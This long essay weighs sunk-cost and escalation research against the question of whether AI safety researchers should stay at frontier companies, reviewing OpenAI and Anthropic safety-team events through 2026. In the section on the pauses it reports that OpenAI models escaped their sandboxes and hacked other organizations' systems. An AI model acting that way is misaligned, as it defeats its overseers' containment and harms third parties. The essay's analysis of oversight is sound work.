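Continuing after bad news is the right choice when the results people can expect from now on are better than those of the best alternative. Arkes and Blumer write that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions." For example, a company that has spent $90 million on a plant, needs another $10 million to finish it and now expects it to earn only $30 million should go ahead, unless someone will pay more than $20 million for the half-built site. By this standard, continuing is a mistake only if people could have seen that something else was better, so the fact that they continued doesn't prove they were biased.

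Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, since nobody in their right mind would stop construction with "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground." They call this reasoning irrational, and it is if the steel matters only because someone paid for it. But a rational government could also let construction continue, because finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one.

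### Ambiguous results

Simonson and Staw (1992) cite two early critiques of escalation research, by Northcraft and Wolf in 1984 and Michael Bowen in 1987, which argued that people may put more into a losing course of action because they lack information, and that doing so can make economic sense. An observer who later learns how the project ended has information that the decision-maker lacked.

In his dissertation, *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) suggested that participants in the earlier experiments may never have seen a course of action that had truly failed. He gave 208 students an investment task, varying how ambiguous the results were and whether the students had a standard to judge them by. Students reinvested more when they saw the results as ambiguous and stopped when they saw them as clearly bad. Having a standard also reduced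 reinvestment when students thought performance was below it.

This result depends partly on how students perceived the feedback, and a student who wants to continue may be quicker to call bad results ambiguous. A later laboratory study, *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment*, is more convincing because the experimenters controlled the ambiguity. People made repeated decisions about how much to spend on marketing a software product. The early feedback was clear for some and ambiguous for others, and then everyone got bad news. Only those whose early feedback was ambiguous increased their spending, and they increased it less if they had a standard to judge by.

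When results have been going up and down, another bad one is weaker evidence of a trend, so some of that extra spending may have been sensible. People could also have been too slow to notice that the results had changed, and the study's main result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Bowen (1990), in *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*, argued that "throwing good money after bad" assumes people can tell good money from bad in advance. Nobody could have known for certain in 1976 which strategy would rescue the office equipment company Addressograph-Multigraph, although commentators later blamed its collapse on its chairman's blunders. Bowen concluded that researchers can't claim both that people throw good money after bad and that they decide under uncertainty. He wanted to judge managers by how reasonably they reached a decision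 instead of by how it turned out.

He is right that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, but people can still make mistakes under uncertainty. In the poker experiments described earlier, nobody knew the next card, yet paying to see it was a mistake whenever the chance of losing was too high. Career decisions don't have exact odds, but a forecast can be more or less reasonable given the evidence.

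A pattern of growing investment does not show that anyone made an error. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a computer model of how people recommit resources to a project. The model produced "escalation" without any decision errors.

### When the past is relevant

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is often rational to let past spending affect a decision. The spending may have given people useful information. A safety researcher who has spent four years at a company knows who makes its decisions and which arguments they listen to, which a new employee would need time to learn. Past spending can also leave people with fewer options. Someone who used up their savings to move for the job may not be able to afford six months without pay while looking for another, and someone close to retirement has less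 time to build a second career.

McAfee and colleagues also point to reputation. Managers may stop giving important work to a researcher who threatens to resign after every lost argument, so a researcher can need some persistence to have any influence.

All of these reasons are consistent with the rule about sunk costs. The four years matter because the researcher can use the knowledge now, and the empty bank account matters because it limits what the researcher can now afford. Someone who had the same knowledge, savings and reputation without having spent those years should make the same choice.

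*Mnemonomics* (2011) attributes sunk cost bias to limited memory. A person who has forgotten exactly why they started something can reason that they wouldn't have put so much into it without good reason. That is a fair inference for someone who usually chooses carefully, but their earlier investment is weak evidence once they have learned things they didn't know at the start.

People also face options they can't rank. According to the business school IESE, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that such incomplete preferences can make it rational to stick with a choice, because doing so keeps a person's decisions consistent. A researcher may be unable to say whether access to a company's models is worth more than the freedom to publish at a university. A slightly worse year at the company wouldn't settle the matter, and moving back and forth would waste time. A very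 bad year might, though, so incomplete preferences don't justify ignoring all bad news.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the influence premise is true at their company. Staying is worth 10 if it is true and −2 if it is false, perhaps because the researcher would then be helping the company build dangerous models faster. Leaving for an outside job is worth 2 either way. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

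If *p* is the probability that the premise is true, the expected value of staying is

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2.

Staying is worth more than leaving, which has a value of 2, when *p* is above 1/3. If *p* is 0.6, staying is worth 5.2, so the researcher should stay. The calculation doesn't include the years already spent at the company.

Then the company weakens a safety commitment. Suppose the probability of this happening in a given period is 0.3 if the premise is true and 0.7 if it is false. The researcher can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the news should change their mind. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The researcher starts with odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The new odds are about 0.64, which is a probability of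 0.64/1.64, or about 0.39. At that probability, the researcher should still stay.

A second weakened commitment lowers the probability to 0.22, and now the researcher should leave. But suppose the company then withholds a release on safety grounds, which is twice as likely if the premise is true. That raises the probability to 0.36, just enough to make staying better again.

The last column of the table is for a second researcher, who treats each weakened commitment as only slightly unfavorable (a likelihood ratio of 0.8) but gives the withheld release its full weight.

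| Evidence so far | Probability, first researcher | Value of staying | Better choice | Probability, second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 5.2 | Stay | 0.60 |
| One weakened commitment | 0.39 | 2.7 | Stay | 0.55 |
| Two weakened commitments | 0.22 | 0.6 | Leave | 0.49 |
| Two weakened commitments and a withheld release | 0.36 | 2.3 | Stay | 0.66 |

After two bad events, the second researcher still puts the probability at 0.49 and sees no reason to leave. It would take five such events to bring it below 1/3. After two bad events and one good one, this researcher is more confident than at the start. The biased evaluation that Schultze's team reported could keep someone in a job this way, because the person applies the decision rule correctly at every step but uses the wrong probability.

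We can call the number wrong only because the example says what the right one is. In real life, the second researcher might honestly believe that companies weaken commitments almost as often when their safety staff have influence as when they don't, because competition forces them to. If that is correct, 0.8 is the right ratio and the first researcher is overreacting. It would be a sign of bias if the second researcher treated the same event at a rival company as much worse news.

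Someone who started out more hopeful may also stay in the job without being biased. A researcher who began at 0.8 and weighed everything as the first researcher did would be at 0.42 after two weakened commitments, and should stay. A third would lower the probability to 0.24.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that once we know whether the premise is true, one event doesn't make the next more or less likely, which is often doubtful. If a company announces a weaker policy in March and applies it in June, the researcher has seen one decision twice, and the probability of the premise should stay at 0.39. In other cases, the first change might make a second likely either way, with a probability of 0.7 if the premise is true and 0.8 if it is false. The second event would then lower the probability of the premise only to 0.36. Good news can overlap in the same way, for example if a company withholds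 a release mainly to calm criticism of its last policy change.

The right choice depends as much on the researcher's alternatives as on the evidence. If an outside evaluator offered the researcher a job worth 4, staying would be better only while the probability was above 1/2, so the first weakened commitment would justify leaving. If leaving were worth nothing, the threshold would fall to 1/6, and the researcher should stay even after the second. Two colleagues who agree completely about the company could therefore make opposite choices because only one has a good offer.

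Staying for a while below the threshold can make sense if waiting would settle the question. Suppose one more year would show for certain whether the premise is true, and that if it is false, leaving then would have a total value of 1, compared with 2 for leaving now. After two bad events, waiting is worth 0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 1, or about 3, so it is better than leaving now. But people can give this reason every year. If the year is likely to bring only more ambiguous evidence, waiting loses most of its value, and a researcher who has already waited twice for a decisive year should doubt that the third will be different.

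### Unvested equity is a future payoff

Unvested equity should count toward the value of staying in this comparison. If a researcher has worked at a company for three years and will receive $500,000 in shares after a fourth, the shares are much like a very large salary for that year.

A researcher who leaves keeps any shares that have already vested, so those shares are a reason to stay only if the researcher's work could noticeably change their value. The shares could still affect how the researcher judges evidence, because someone who owns part of a company has an interest in believing it is doing well.

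In the worked example, suppose the researcher values the unvested shares at 2 units of influence. Staying is then worth 12*p*, and the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/6. After two weakened commitments, the probability is 0.22, so this researcher would stay, but only for the money, because leaving is still better on influence alone.

A financial motive isn't necessarily bad, since the researcher may have a family to support or may plan to give the money away. But a researcher who stays for the shares and tells others it is for influence misleads them about how much influence the job offers. Someone who says "I can't leave now, after waiting three years for these shares" may be making a sound decision if the shares are worth another year's work, even though it sounds like a sunk cost error. It would be an error if the shares had become nearly worthless and the researcher stayed because of the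 three years.

### Quitting too early

People can also give up on something that is still worth doing. Heath (1995) argued in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* that past spending can make people quit too early. He proposed that people set a mental budget for a type of expense and track their spending against it, and he found support in a laboratory study with real money. According to Fennema (2008), students in the study sometimes stopped investing even when the future benefits were greater than the future costs.

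Someone might budget $500 for repairing an old car, spend it all, and then learn that another $50 would make the car worth $400 more. The repair is a good deal, but a person who treats the budget as a fixed limit will refuse it. A safety researcher can make the same mistake with time. Someone who joined a company intending to "give it three years" may leave after the third because the time is up, even if they have just gained the influence they came for.

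*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports a similar pattern. In its first poker experiment, the 51 players became less likely to continue the more bets they had already made in a round. They may have felt they had spent enough, but each new card also cost twice as much as the last, so the rising price may be the only reason they stopped.

Whether people stay too long or quit too early may depend on the last mistake they made. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) studied managers who make decisions about new products. In the first experiment, 126 managers imagined that they had recommended an airbag sensor project that had already cost €15.68 million, and they had to decide whether to spend another €3 million to launch it. Before deciding, they read about their last project, a brake sensor. Half read that they had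 recommended launching it and that it had failed. The others read that they had advised against launching it and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product.

Nickel and colleagues treated stopping work on the airbag sensor as the right answer because the sensor was going to miss all of the company's targets. Managers who had missed an opportunity last time were more willing to continue, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale (p = .036).

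A project that misses a target may still be worth at least as much as the alternatives. The sensor would bring in €250,000 a year, so it would take 12 years to earn back the €3 million. That is a poor return in most industries, but the case against continuing depends on how long the sensor would sell.

The second experiment had a clearer right answer. The 176 managers first chose whether to continue or sell a project developing self-repairing concrete, and then learned that their choice was wrong, whichever it was. They then returned to an adhesive project whose expected value had fallen to $1.17 million. They could sell the technology immediately for $1.8 million, but 64% recommended continuing. Those who had wrongly given up on the concrete were again more willing to continue, by 0.7 points (p = .041).

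The evidence for this second difference is weak. The managers' own choices determined which mistake they made, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The difference appears in an analysis that adjusts for the managers' attitude to risk and knowledge of the industry, but the raw correlation between the type of mistake and willingness to continue was only 0.06. Neither experiment included managers who hadn't made a mistake, so we can't tell whether missing an opportunity made people persist or backing a failure made them cautious. Nickel and colleagues expected regret to explain the effect, but the type of mistake didn't clearly change how much regret managers anticipated overall.

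If the effect is real, safety researchers might decide whether to stay at a company by reacting to a previous employer instead of the current one. A researcher who quit just before the company's safety team won an important argument might stay too long at the next company, while one who spent years being ignored might leave the next after a single setback.

Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, tested whether people who can't decide would be better off making a change. He set up a website where people could let a virtual coin settle a difficult decision. A 2016 version of the study reports 22,511 usable coin tosses, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job. If the toss favored a change, the website encouraged people to make it within two months. Levitt surveyed participants two and six months after the toss.

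On important decisions, about 56% of the people who answered had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% we would expect if they had ignored it. People whose toss came up for change were therefore about 12 percentage points more likely to have changed, and they were also happier after six months. To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt divided the difference in happiness by the difference in the share of people who had changed. For important decisions, happiness rose by about one standard deviation, which is very large. Quitting a job, estimated separately, also had a large positive effect. After two months, the effect for important decisions was not statistically significant.

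People who are truly undecided should on average do about equally well whether they change course or stay. If they do better by changing, they were probably too cautious. This is a reason to think that wavering employees stay too long more often than they quit too early.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Because so few people followed the coin, the calculation multiplies the happiness gap between the two groups, and any bias in it, by about eight. At six months Levitt had only 8,159 completed surveys. People who followed the coin were also more likely to respond: among participants whose friend or relative reported what they had done, about 86% of those who followed it completed the two-month survey, compared with about 80% of those who didn't. Most participants came through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* and tended to be young, male and highly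 educated, so they don't represent the public, though they are perhaps less different from AI safety staff.

Levitt measured happiness, but a safety researcher who joined a company to influence it also cares about what happens there. Leaving could make the researcher much happier but the company's decisions worse. Levitt's results are therefore most useful to researchers who think they could do about as much good elsewhere and are staying mainly because they can't make up their minds.

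## How much influence safety staff have had

In the worked example, the researcher's best choice depended on how likely the influence premise was to be true. The evidence on this premise is mixed and comes from a handful of public events at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave its best-known safety team far less computing power than the team expected and then disbanded the team, and Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause. But in 2026 both companies paused some training, and OpenAI shelved a model. For almost all of these events, we can't tell what the company would have done without its safety staff.

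### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute is computing power, which mostly means access to specialized chips. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

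OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after promising it 20% of its computing power, and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20%. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra chips between the quarterly budgets, but these sources said executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Tech Brew reports that a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

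How badly OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. The table compares these readings with a share of 1% to 2%, assuming that both are percentages of the same total.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | What the team got, as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | 5% to 10% |
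| 5% in each of four years | 5% | 20% to 40% |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1% to 2% | About all of it |

The last reading makes little sense as a research plan, since the team was supposed to solve the problem within those four years. But under that reading, OpenAI could have given the team too little compute without strictly breaking its pledge. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

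In its defense, OpenAI also told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, not to a single team. The announcement partly supports this, because it called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" and said many teams would contribute. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which is narrower than AI safety in general. Without a published account of what OpenAI spent, outsiders can't check either version.

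Safety staff clearly had some influence over the promise. OpenAI credits the announcement to Leike and Sutskever, so the heads of a safety team got the company to publicly commit a large amount of compute, but they then couldn't get it. Most of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the staff rebelled until he returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough standing to argue for its budget. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

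If the first version is right, the team's influence depended on one well-connected founder and disappeared with him, so researchers elsewhere have reason to ask who protects their team. If the second is right, even a co-founder couldn't get the chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some presumably had a grievance, though Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." It's unclear whether OpenAI treated the team worse than others, because every research team at an AI company wants more chips and nobody has published how often OpenAI refused the other teams.

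### The dissolved teams

Superalignment was the first of several OpenAI safety teams to close or change hands.

| Team | What OpenAI did | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, about 25 people | Disbanded it in May 2024 | Members moved to other teams |
| Mission alignment, seven people | Disbanded it in early 2026 | Members moved to other teams |
| Safety systems | Put it under a vice president of research and safety in mid-2026 | It continued under a new head |
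| Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | Split it up in August 2026, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity |

The closure of OpenAI's mission alignment team is less informative than the closure of Superalignment. Gizmodo describes mission alignment as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Losing its seven members probably affects model safety less than losing the 25 people on Superalignment, who were researching how to control models.

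The dispute over preparedness is partly about what counts as disbanding a team. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. That is close to what the *Financial Times* had described. The more important question is whether anyone still has the job of adding up the risks from all three areas and can hold back a release because of them.

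Moving safety staff into research teams could increase their influence. A separate team may find out about a model late and have to argue with people it hardly knows, while a safety researcher who works beside the developers can change how they train the model from the start. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and more emphasis on testing models under development. The later mergers are consistent with that plan. But a safety researcher whose manager is also responsible for research progress may find it harder to recommend a delay. TNW notes that the 2026 merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

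OpenAI was also reorganizing much more than its safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer, and Altman's deputy all left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. Safety leaders left around then too. If a company is replacing managers in every area, the loss of a safety team is weaker evidence that it has turned against safety.

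Still, safety staff do not look powerful on any reading of these events. They could not keep their own teams together, which most influential groups in a company manage to do. Tech Brew reports that when the *New Yorker* asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have known what the researchers did, so I wouldn't put much weight on the reply.

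### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

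Anthropic (2026) compares the policy's results with what it had hoped for and claims three successes. The policy pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The stricter safeguards it required for more capable models proved feasible, and Anthropic has used them for the relevant models since May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's announcement. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

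Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

1. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible."

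Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but that this would have defeated the purpose. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the reports.

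In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepts most of the successes Anthropic claims but argues that the company has basically given up on hard commitments. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

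At least one member of the safety staff wanted the pledge dropped, so its removal was not simply a defeat for them. By his own account, Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for working at Anthropic in his 80,000 Hours interview, pushed for the revision for about a year and led the work on it. He thinks a company that paused alone would achieve little while less careful rivals carried on. He also says the old policy created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other conclusion could have forced a pause. That resembles the biased evaluation Schultze's team found in students, except that here a rule created the motive.

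A person who joined to reduce risk changed one of Anthropic's most important policies, which is evidence that safety staff can shape the company's decisions. But the content of the change is evidence against Anthropic's influence on regulators, since the company itself says government action did not follow as it had hoped. Whoever was behind the decision, people who joined because they believed the company would stop if necessary have lost that reason.

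Some of the credit for the spread of such policies belongs to outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed and promoted the idea in 2023 with Karnofsky, before he worked at Anthropic. Rivals that adopted similar frameworks soon after Anthropic may have been following its example, but they had also heard the same arguments and faced the same questions from governments.

### The pauses and the shelved model

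The best evidence that safety staff have had influence comes from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer and autumn. In September, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. More than 1,100 employees had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it came out, and both companies endorsed it.

Unlike publishing a framework, stopping training or withholding a finished model gives a company's rivals time to catch up. OpenAI gave its rivals that time while it was preparing to sell shares. If safety staff caused that, they have a good deal of influence.

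But a company with no safety researchers might also have paused. Axios cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI's most powerful models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organizations' systems. An incident like that would alarm even executives with no particular interest in long-term safety, because it exposes a company to lawsuits and official investigations, and buyers of its shares would want assurance that it won't happen again.

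Serious incidents and safety staff can both contribute to a company's decision to pause. After an incident, someone has to work out what went wrong, judge whether it could happen again and propose a remedy, and safety staff are well placed to do that. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company would pause after a serious incident with a probability of 0.7 if it had safety staff and 0.4 if it didn't. Safety staff would then have made the difference in about three of every seven pauses, even though every pause followed an incident. If the probability without safety staff were 0.65, they would have made the difference in only about one pause in fourteen. An outsider would see the same events in both cases.

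OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is stronger evidence of safety staff's influence than the pauses are, because it followed tests of the model itself. If no one had designed the tests, run them and reported the results, OpenAI would have had less reason to hold the model back. But the earlier incidents may have made executives take seriously results that they would have explained away a year before. A safety researcher could reasonably be pleased by the decision and still doubt that the same results would have stopped a release in 2025.

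The letter is harder to interpret. It had so many signatures that its support almost certainly extended well beyond the safety teams. The companies may have endorsed it because their employees persuaded them, or because their leaders already agreed and found the letter useful. Employees may also have been more willing to sign once they knew that their leaders wouldn't object. It is also easy for a company to endorse a letter when it doesn't yet have to give anything up to honor it.

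Employees can change a company's decisions when large numbers of them might leave. In OpenAI's early years, executives considered a plan to make rival governments compete to fund the company, and abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. In November 2023, a staff rebellion reversed the firing of the chief executive within days. But the head of the Superalignment team had voted for that firing, so employees as a group can be powerful even when safety staff are not.

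### Does inside safety work help at all?

Some critics think safety work inside AI companies increases risk. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives four reasons. First, safety researchers can't keep up with other engineers, who keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more things. Second, safety methods make models easier to sell, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities. Third, competition may lead managers to assign safety researchers work they never signed up for. Fourth, looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers.

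The first reason, that nobody could ever make these systems safe, applies equally to safety research at a university. It supports stopping AI development, which Ellen may well accept, rather than doing the research elsewhere. The second reason has better support. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came from researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human preferences. It also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

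Dario Amodei's career at OpenAI is an even harder case for defenders of inside work. He oversaw safety teams there before co-founding Anthropic, and he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. OpenAI's leaders backed him, and the result was GPT-3. He had enormous influence, and critics think he used it to speed up the race. He expected a lead to allow more time for safety work. Whether it did depends on how soon someone else would have built a similar model, which people still dispute.

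Defenders reply that the jobs will exist whoever takes them. One reader who responded to Ellen argued that whoever took the job instead would usually be less skilled and less concerned about safety. The reader added that beliefs within an organization tend to converge, so a company's staff will end up more worried about catastrophe if some of them keep warning about it. The same reader thought concerned engineers outside the safety teams might matter most, since colleagues can't dismiss their warnings as part of the job. An 80,000 Hours staff member also disagreed with Ellen and said that working at a leading AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

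The replacement argument is strongest for one person deciding alone. Suppose a researcher would reduce risk by 3 units and her replacement would reduce it by 2, but either would add 2 units by speeding up development. The speed-up happens either way, so she reduces risk by 1 unit by taking the job. If her replacement would also reduce risk by 3 units, her taking the job makes no difference.

Ellen replies that this is the wrong comparison because the question is what a whole community should do. If hundreds of people refused these jobs and career advisers stopped recommending them, companies couldn't replace everyone with someone equally good, and outsiders would notice. Ellen would prefer the companies to have less talented and less respectable-looking staff. That might slow development and make regulation more likely, but it would also leave the people building powerful models with less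 help when something goes wrong. No one has tried a collective refusal like this, and an individual researcher can't bring one about by resigning.

How much influence safety staff have had matters to both sides' arguments. Defenders assume that a company with concerned employees makes different decisions, so their case is weaker if a safety team can't get chips. The critics' claim about appearances is stronger if safety staff change little, because the company then gets a reputation for safety without giving up much. If safety staff did help to stop a release in 2026, critics have to show that the benefit was smaller than the harm from years of making models more useful.

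### Evidence that would make the record clearer

The record is ambiguous enough that two careful people could reach opposite conclusions. The table uses the researcher from the worked example, who initially gave the influence premise a 0.6 probability of being true, and considers only the events at OpenAI. The numbers are illustrative likelihood ratios, so a value below 1 is evidence against the premise.

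| Event at OpenAI | Hopeful reader | Skeptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Compute pledge and its outcome | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Closed and merged teams | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pauses and shelved model | 2 | 1.2 |
| Resulting probability | 0.55 | 0.15 |

With the payoffs in that example, the researcher should stay if the probability is above 1/3, so the hopeful reader stays and the skeptical reader leaves. None of their ratios is absurd. Someone at Anthropic should give these events much less weight, since OpenAI's treatment of its teams is weak evidence of how another company treats its staff.

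A few kinds of evidence would help the two readers agree. OpenAI, whose four-year pledge ends in July 2027, could publish how much compute it has spent on superintelligence alignment. Companies could keep a dated record of what safety staff recommended before each major release and what managers decided, including the recommendations they rejected. The record would be most useful where following the advice required a sacrifice, because managers who take advice they already agreed with haven't been influenced.

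How the pauses end would also help separate the explanations. Safety staff probably had a real say if a company restarts training once it has met conditions they wrote down beforehand, and probably didn't if it restarts when the press loses interest. A company would provide stronger evidence of their influence if it withheld a profitable model because the model failed a test with a limit set in advance, when there had been no public incident for months and no investigation was under way.

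Anthropic's new policy will regularly produce some evidence of how much influence safety staff have. Its roadmap sets public goals, and the company has promised to grade its own progress. If Anthropic delays a model because it missed a goal, that would suggest that safety staff can still delay releases without a formal pledge to pause. If it misses several goals and releases every model on time, the critics who said it had given up on hard commitments will have a much stronger case.

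## Whether escalation explains who stays and who leaves

People at frontier AI companies have seen much the same mixed evidence and made different choices. Some resigned, some moved to a rival company, and at least one kept his job after saying publicly that a departing colleague was right. Escalation could explain some of these differences, but so could honest disagreement, money, or that people who lose faith in a company tend to leave it. The public cases count against the simplest version of the escalation account, in which people stay by denying bad news, but they can't show why any particular person stayed.

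### What each explanation predicts

If safety staff are escalating their commitment, bad news would change the minds of founders and public champions of the strategy less than those of later recruits, because they have more to justify. People whose first reason for staying no longer holds would find another reason instead of leaving. New leaders would abandon the strategy more readily than the leaders who chose it, as new executives at California banks seemed to do with their predecessors' loans.

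Warranted persistence, financial motives and selective departure can produce some of the same behavior as escalation. In selective departure, people who lose confidence leave, so those who remain look loyal even if nobody is defending a past choice.

| Prediction of escalation | Warranted persistence | Financial motives | Selective departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and champions change their minds less than recruits | True only if they started out more confident or know more | True while they own more shares | Long-serving staff look more confident because the doubters have gone |
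| Reasons for staying change when the first one fails | Possible, but new facts should also give people reasons to leave | Reasons may change, but departures follow the dates when shares vest | People who found a new reason are the ones still there |
| New leaders reverse course more readily | True only if they have new information or different views | Not true if they hold as many shares | Depends on whether doubts about the strategy drove the old leader out |

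Founders are especially hard to judge because confident people barely change their estimates even when they treat the evidence fairly. Suppose a founder gives the influence premise a 95% chance of being true and a recruit gives it 60%. Both decide that a broken promise should halve the odds. The founder's estimate drops to about 90% and the recruit's to about 43%. Only the recruit sounds shaken, although both gave the broken promise the same weight.

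### Founders and champions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, did not deny the bad news of 2026. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he published an essay in September calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

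Amodei's essay is evidence that he can admit danger, but it gives little evidence of whether he has become less sure of the strategy he founded the company on. A founder can call for the whole industry to slow down and still believe that his company must stay in front if the others don't.

A remark by Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, raises the same difficulty. In a thread quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. Senior people have usually invested more, so escalation might lead them to play the danger down. Their concern doesn't rule escalation out, though, because danger is part of the argument for building AI at a careful company. Someone who thinks a reckless rival would otherwise win has more reason to keep going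 as the technology gets more frightening. To test escalation, we would need to know whether senior staff still think that Anthropic's place at the frontier reduces the danger, and Marks didn't address that.

Two people who championed safety practices at OpenAI have publicly turned against part of what they helped to build. David Robinson led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and called for a different safety culture. Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, along with a response from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment," which means releasing models step by step and learning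 from how people use them.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told Brundage not to regret it. He called iterative deployment a massive success, and argued that if scaling much further is now too dangerous, the releases are how everyone found out. By that reasoning, no result could count against the policy, because a harmless release shows that it works and a harmful one shows that we learn from releases. A better version of the argument would compare releasing models with other ways of discovering the same dangers, and that comparison might or might not favor release. Brundage then said he didn't object to learning from experience, and narrowed his complaint to releasing products with known flaws when nobody learned anything sooner as a result.

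Robinson and Brundage are poor evidence about champions in general, because champions who change their minds are more likely to make the news than those who don't. Brundage also expressed his regret after leaving the company, when doing so could no longer get him in trouble with his managers.

The prediction about new leaders hasn't really been tested, since Amodei still runs Anthropic and Sam Altman still runs OpenAI. Both companies have paused some training under the leaders who chose the strategy, so a company can retreat at least partly without changing leaders. Changing leaders might not be enough to cause a retreat, either. Anthropic's founders were new leaders who had left OpenAI, and they also built frontier models. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes a chain of companies founded because somebody didn't trust the existing ones to win the race. A successor chosen for believing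 in the strategy may be no more willing to give it up than the founder was.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He was not on a safety team. When he announced his resignation in September 2026, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry.

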